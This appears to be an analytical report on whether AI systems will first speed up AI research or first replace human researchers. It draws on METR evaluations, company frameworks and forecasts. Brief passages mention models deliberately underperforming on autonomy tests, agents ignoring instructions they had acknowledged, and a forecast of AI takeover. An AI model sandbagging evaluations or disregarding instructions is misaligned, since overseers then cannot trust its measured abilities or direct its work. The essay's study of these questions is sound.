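A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, success rates were about 20% in 2024, and the benchmark was saturated fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is useful work, but someone else has already chosen the question, designed the experiment and decided that the result was worth publishing.

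Test designers leave these decisions out because they are hard to score. METR added some of them when it updated its measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one new task, models had to design tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models judged philosophical arguments worse than people did.

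AI may be getting better at smaller research decisions. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, then had various models suggest the next step without seeing what happened afterwards. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

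Long projects are also harder than their separate parts. If a project has 20 steps and an agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting them all right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. An agent that notices its mistakes can go back and correct them, so the real chance could be much higher, but Kirgis's agents did this badly. They also ignored instructions they had acknowledged earlier, such as rules on exploration time and paper length.

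Anthropic argues that the missing skills may not hold progress back much. Major new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. If that's right, tests with scores cover most of the work that drives AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much leading AI companies depend on open-ended research.

### Early tests and late evidence

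A company can run an autonomy test before it releases a model, or even before its own staff start using it. METR's time horizon tests usually take at least one to two weeks. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and tested it on five tasks, one of which was to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. The aim was to help judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research.

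Uplift takes longer to detect because people first have to use the model. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's rate of progress about doubled around October 2025, but METR did not publish its estimate of the speed-up until November 2026.

Autonomy tests tend to make AI look readier for real work than it is. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites records of real work at OpenAI and Google, where AI can complete only much shorter tasks than benchmark trends would predict. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those trends implied. But people choose which tasks to give the agents, and if they hand over messier work as the models improve, the success rate can stay flat. OpenAI's finding that people had to step in during many successful tasks is harder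 to explain this way.

An autonomy test can also understate AI's ability if the harness is poor or the model deliberately underperforms. Measures of uplift can be wrong in either direction too, since staff surveys tend to exaggerate the gain and trials can leave out the tasks AI helps with most.

Low scores on autonomy tests are generally more informative than high ones, as with Gemini 3 Pro's results on RE-Bench. The tests have therefore become less useful as models have approached the threshold.

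AI companies could get more realistic evidence before release by copying Kirgis's method. They have plenty of unpublished finished research, and the people who did it could judge a new model's attempt at the same questions. The companies could also give a few researchers who don't know the answers the same time and budget, which would supply the missing human comparison. The AI use would cost only about $3,000 a project. The greater demand would be on the experts' time, because they need days to review each attempt properly.

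## Which criterion is likely to be crossed first

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have ranked the two criteria in opposite orders. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework put faster research at a lower level than full automation. The company removed the ranked levels in 2025 but still recommends stronger security for automation. When Anthropic split its threshold in March 2025, it gave the lower number, AI R&D-4, to AI that can replace an entry-level researcher, and the higher number, AI R&D-5, to AI that dramatically speeds up progress.

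These rankings are compatible because the companies set different thresholds. Suppose junior researchers do half of a laboratory's work, and AI takes over all of it at ten times their speed. Labour rises by a factor of 1.8 and, by the square-root rule, research goes 1.35 times as fast. The AI has reached AI R&D-4, but research is still well short of double its original pace. Full automation is much harder to reach than replacing junior staff, so Google had good reason to expect acceleration first.

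### How much of the work each speed-up requires

With a fixed supply of chips, the square-root rule requires *P*² times the labour to make research *P* times as fast. If AI works *k* times faster than people, the share of the work it has to do is

*s* = (1 − 1/*P*²) / (1 − 1/*k*)

When *k* is smaller than *P*², this share exceeds 100%. AI could then replace every researcher and still be too slow to meet the uplift criterion.

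| Uplift bar | Gain in the pace of research | Labour needed | AI's share at 10x human speed | AI's share at 100x human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant for every researcher (OpenAI's High) | 1.4x | 2x | 56% | 51% |
| Research on methods doubles in pace | 2x | 4x | 83% | 76% |
| AI progress as a whole doubles in pace, through better methods alone | 3x | 9x | 99% | 90% |
| A new generation in a fifth of the time (OpenAI's Critical) | 5x | 25x | Out of reach | 97% |

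The third row corresponds to Anthropic's current threshold, using the company's example in which computing power and algorithms normally contribute equally. AI that worked ten times faster than people would have to do 99% of the research to reach that threshold, so the company would meet both criteria at almost the same time. If the AI worked eight times faster, full automation would come first. Therefore, a "doubling" can come well before full automation or after it, depending on what doubles.

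### Why uplift may come first

AI has to master every necessary step of research to meet a strict autonomy criterion, but only most of them to double the pace. Suppose research consists of ten equally long tasks, and AI has an 80% chance of mastering each one by a certain date. If the chances are independent, AI has an 11% chance of mastering all ten and a 38% chance of mastering at least nine, which is enough for a doubling if AI works ten times faster than people. In practice, a model that is good at one kind of research tends to be good at others. That brings the two probabilities closer together, but the chance of mastering all ten can never be higher than the chance of mastering at least nine.

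Producing training data could be one of the last steps to be automated. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can produce its own training problems in mathematics and coding, because checking an answer is easier than finding it. Where answers are hard to check, models may need more data from people, or a new way of learning from fewer examples. A laboratory that still needed experts to write or grade such data would not have automated its whole pipeline, even if everything else ran much faster.

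METR made a related criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, because it thought the report overlooked the chance that AI would substantially speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's declaration in November fits that criticism, since it was based on AI speeding up research and not on AI replacing the staff.

OpenAI may have crossed an uplift threshold that month too. The blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that the company rated a model called Astra 6.2 as High for self-improvement. It also reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already speeding up training and releases, and that he expected further acceleration over the next twelve months. Google has not announced that it has reached its acceleration level.

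The evidence for a real doubling is open to dispute. METR would not be surprised by any speed-up at Anthropic between 1.3x and 3x, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's reasons for caution. The index METR used covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, making any later period look fast. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, mentions sceptics who think Anthropic's growth comes from its spending on compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but companies also use chips to run experiments and agents, and more chips for those uses could speed up research too.

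### Why autonomy may come first

Scarce compute is the main reason to expect AI to meet the replacement criterion first. If a lack of compute keeps AI from doubling the pace of progress, AI can replace every researcher without ever meeting the uplift criterion.

A test based on outcomes also takes time. Anthropic looks for a faster pace over at least three generations of models. Suppose a model that can replace the whole staff finishes training in January, and each new generation takes four months. The three models it helps to build would arrive in May, September and the following January, so the evidence of a doubling would be complete a year after AI became able to replace people.

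Those four months are what *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the generation time, the time taken to go once around the feedback loop. The paper considers this factor neglected in work on runaway growth. Anthropic can avoid much of the delay by acting on the pace it expects, as it did in November, but Google's "has been used" wording does not allow this.

AI can also replace researchers without speeding up research, as when an AI team does the same work for the same money. That situation could last a long time if ideas keep getting harder to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but each unit costs more than the last. If growing difficulty alone would halve the pace of research every year, the square-root rule implies that a laboratory would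 need four times as much labour each year to keep its pace. AI could provide that labour and take over all of the research, but Anthropic's acceleration test excludes this case.

Automated research might also improve only some abilities. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes the common assumption that once AI automates AI research, AI better than people at everything will soon follow, and notes that companies have focused on coding and AI research rather than general intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues' economic model also includes the possibility that AI agents might rapidly improve whatever a benchmark can score, while abilities that matter more widely improve no faster than before. A company might then see a doubling on an index of coding and mathematics but not on a broader index.

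### Forecasts of AI that replaces people

Most published forecasts concern autonomy. The most detailed come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all of its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is an autonomy criterion, but only for coding, so a company could meet it while people still chose the experiments and interpreted the results.

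Until August 2026, the group based this date on METR's time horizons. It was unhappy with the method because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1x means no gain, so the group subtracts 1 and assumes the remainder doubles at regular intervals.

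Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x in August, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that it would be about 20x when the automated coder arrived. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

In this simplified version, the automated coder arrives around May 2028. That date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting value. An uplift of only 1.4x in August delays it by less than seven months, while a doubling time of three and a half months would bring it forward to about November 2027.

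The evidence for the doubling time is weak because it comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The AI Futures Project notes that the first figure is a median for heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean, so some of the rise may be due to a different group or method. Taken at face value, the surveys imply a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo's group calculated about three and a half months after allowing for an unusually capable model, and he lengthened his own estimate to five months, partly in deference to two other forecasters.

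The group also tried extrapolating time horizons and the revenue of the leading AI company. Both methods gave similar dates, which gave Kokotajlo some reassurance. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured the answer they already believed. Brendan, another forecaster, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

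The same trend gives a rough forecast for the uplift criterion. On Kokotajlo's numbers, coding uplift reaches 4x in about eight months, around April 2027. If coding were all of research labour, the research pace would have doubled by then under the square-root rule, 13 months before the automated coder arrives. But if coding were only half of the labour, even infinitely fast coding would make labour at most twice as fast and research 1.4 times as fast. With coding uplift at 20x when the automated coder arrives, coding must make up at least 79% of research labour for the pace to have doubled by then. The forecast for the automated coder therefore does not determine which criterion is crossed first.

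In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the group made its forecasts much earlier. All of its forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, as quoted by thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. Such a system could take over AI research as a whole, which would fully meet the autonomy criterion. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

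The group used METR's measurement of acceleration to forecast automation. This makes sense because faster progress brings every later milestone closer, but a doubling alone doesn't explain the whole change in the forecast. If a milestone was due in mid-2030 and the pace of progress doubled from November 2026, it would arrive in the autumn of 2028. To reach a forecast of 2027, the forecasters also need further acceleration or other evidence that automation is closer than they had thought. Lifland says that METR's report was the largest of many factors that influenced them. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge whether the report justified such a large change.

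thezvi expects a superhuman AI researcher somewhat later. He puts the chance for 2027 at less than 50%, but not much less, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier and worries that some are now going too far. He also reports a prediction by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that AI could take over within six to twelve months. That is a forecast of loss of control, which could happen before or after either criterion is met.

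OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 also concerns autonomy. The company says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express, but the date is a target rather than a forecast. The planned system would also be supervised, so it would not meet a criterion that requires AI to run the entire process alone.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast a more demanding milestone, giving a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI system that could autonomously build its own successor. Since he wrote "could", his forecast would come true even if people went on doing the work. It does not cover how fast such a system would build its successor, so its coming true would not show whether the pace of progress had doubled.

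### Forecasts of faster progress

Forecasts of uplift are rarer, and some recent ones were too low. Zvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

In August 2025 METR published forecasts from a small panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) on whether effective compute would grow three times as fast as before by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The forecast concerns only speed, and tripling is a higher bar than Anthropic's doubling. It predates the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, so the panel might well give higher odds now.

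Forecasts of autonomy have been too early, if Naam is right that AI's progress on real research tasks has fallen behind *AI 2027* and METR's benchmark trend. If forecasters have also tended to expect uplift too late, the gap between the two criteria is probably wider than their dates suggest, and uplift is more likely to come first. The evidence for this pattern is limited, because it compares the pace at Anthropic with the tasks at OpenAI.

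### Whether acceleration could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or training compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This differs from both criteria, since a company could double its pace once and then stay there, or could automate all of its research and find that new ideas had become hard enough to cancel the gain. But if acceleration did sustain itself, a company could go from doubling its pace to full automation in a short time, so it might cross the two criteria close together.

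The condition is a product of three numbers, each of which measures how strongly one part of the loop responds to another:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading models gain about 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must also raise research effort by a factor of 2.7, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

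The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's models gained 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8. If AI gave engineers no benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, each point raised productivity by about 9%, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining acceleration was not happening, but that the loop was getting stronger and might reach the threshold soon.

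Their conclusion depends heavily on rough inputs and could be wrong in either direction. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold. If algorithms improved tenfold while research effort still grew threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the loop would need only 7% per point, less than the 9% they calculate. But the fourfold gain is probably too high. If the gain is instead the 1.4x to 2x from METR's survey, it comes to only 2% to 4% per point, and the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

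That range overlaps with the most prominent sceptical estimate. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI and expects very fast progress compared with almost any other technology, but he disputes that even fully automated research would lead to a sudden explosion. His view is therefore compatible with autonomy without runaway speed, and also with a modest doubling of speed. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next.

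*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* supports part of his case mathematically. It finds that growth that becomes infinite by a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. There is a wide range of possibilities between that and ordinary exponential growth, in which growth keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite. Such progress could easily meet an uplift criterion.

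According to Noahpinion, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from unreliable arithmetic to solving a famous open problem in about three years, and he expects a similar jump in AI's ability to improve itself. If he is right, AI could go quickly from helping researchers to replacing them, and it would hardly matter which criterion was crossed first. The comparison is weaker for choosing a research direction, because a model cannot test a direction as quickly as a proof.

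### Plausible orders

A deliberate slowdown could also change the order. Kokotajlo's group assumed in its dates that nobody would hold AI development back, but by November 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had supported Anthropic's call for a voluntary slowdown. If companies agreed to limit the pace of progress, that pace might never double, even as their models slowly became able to replace researchers.

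Under the definitions companies were using in late 2026, the uplift criterion is most likely to be crossed before the autonomy criterion. Anthropic declared its threshold met based on speed alone, and none of the three leading companies had claimed that AI could replace its research staff. Other orders remain possible for companies that set different thresholds, and for Anthropic if the acceleration it expects does not happen.

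| Order | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|
| Uplift, then autonomy | Compute is not a tight limit, and people remain better at a few necessary steps after AI has taken over most of the others |
| Replacement of junior staff, then uplift, then replacement of the whole staff | Junior work is easy to automate but too small a part of research to double the pace |
| Both at about the same time | AI masters the remaining steps almost together, or the uplift bar is so high that AI has to do nearly all of the work |
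| Autonomy, then uplift | AI at first costs about as much as the people it replaces, and cheaper AI or more chips bring the speed later |
| Autonomy without uplift | Compute limits the pace, harder ideas absorb the extra labour, or companies agree to hold progress back |
| Uplift without autonomy | A necessary step resists automation indefinitely, but AI speeds up the rest enough to double the pace |
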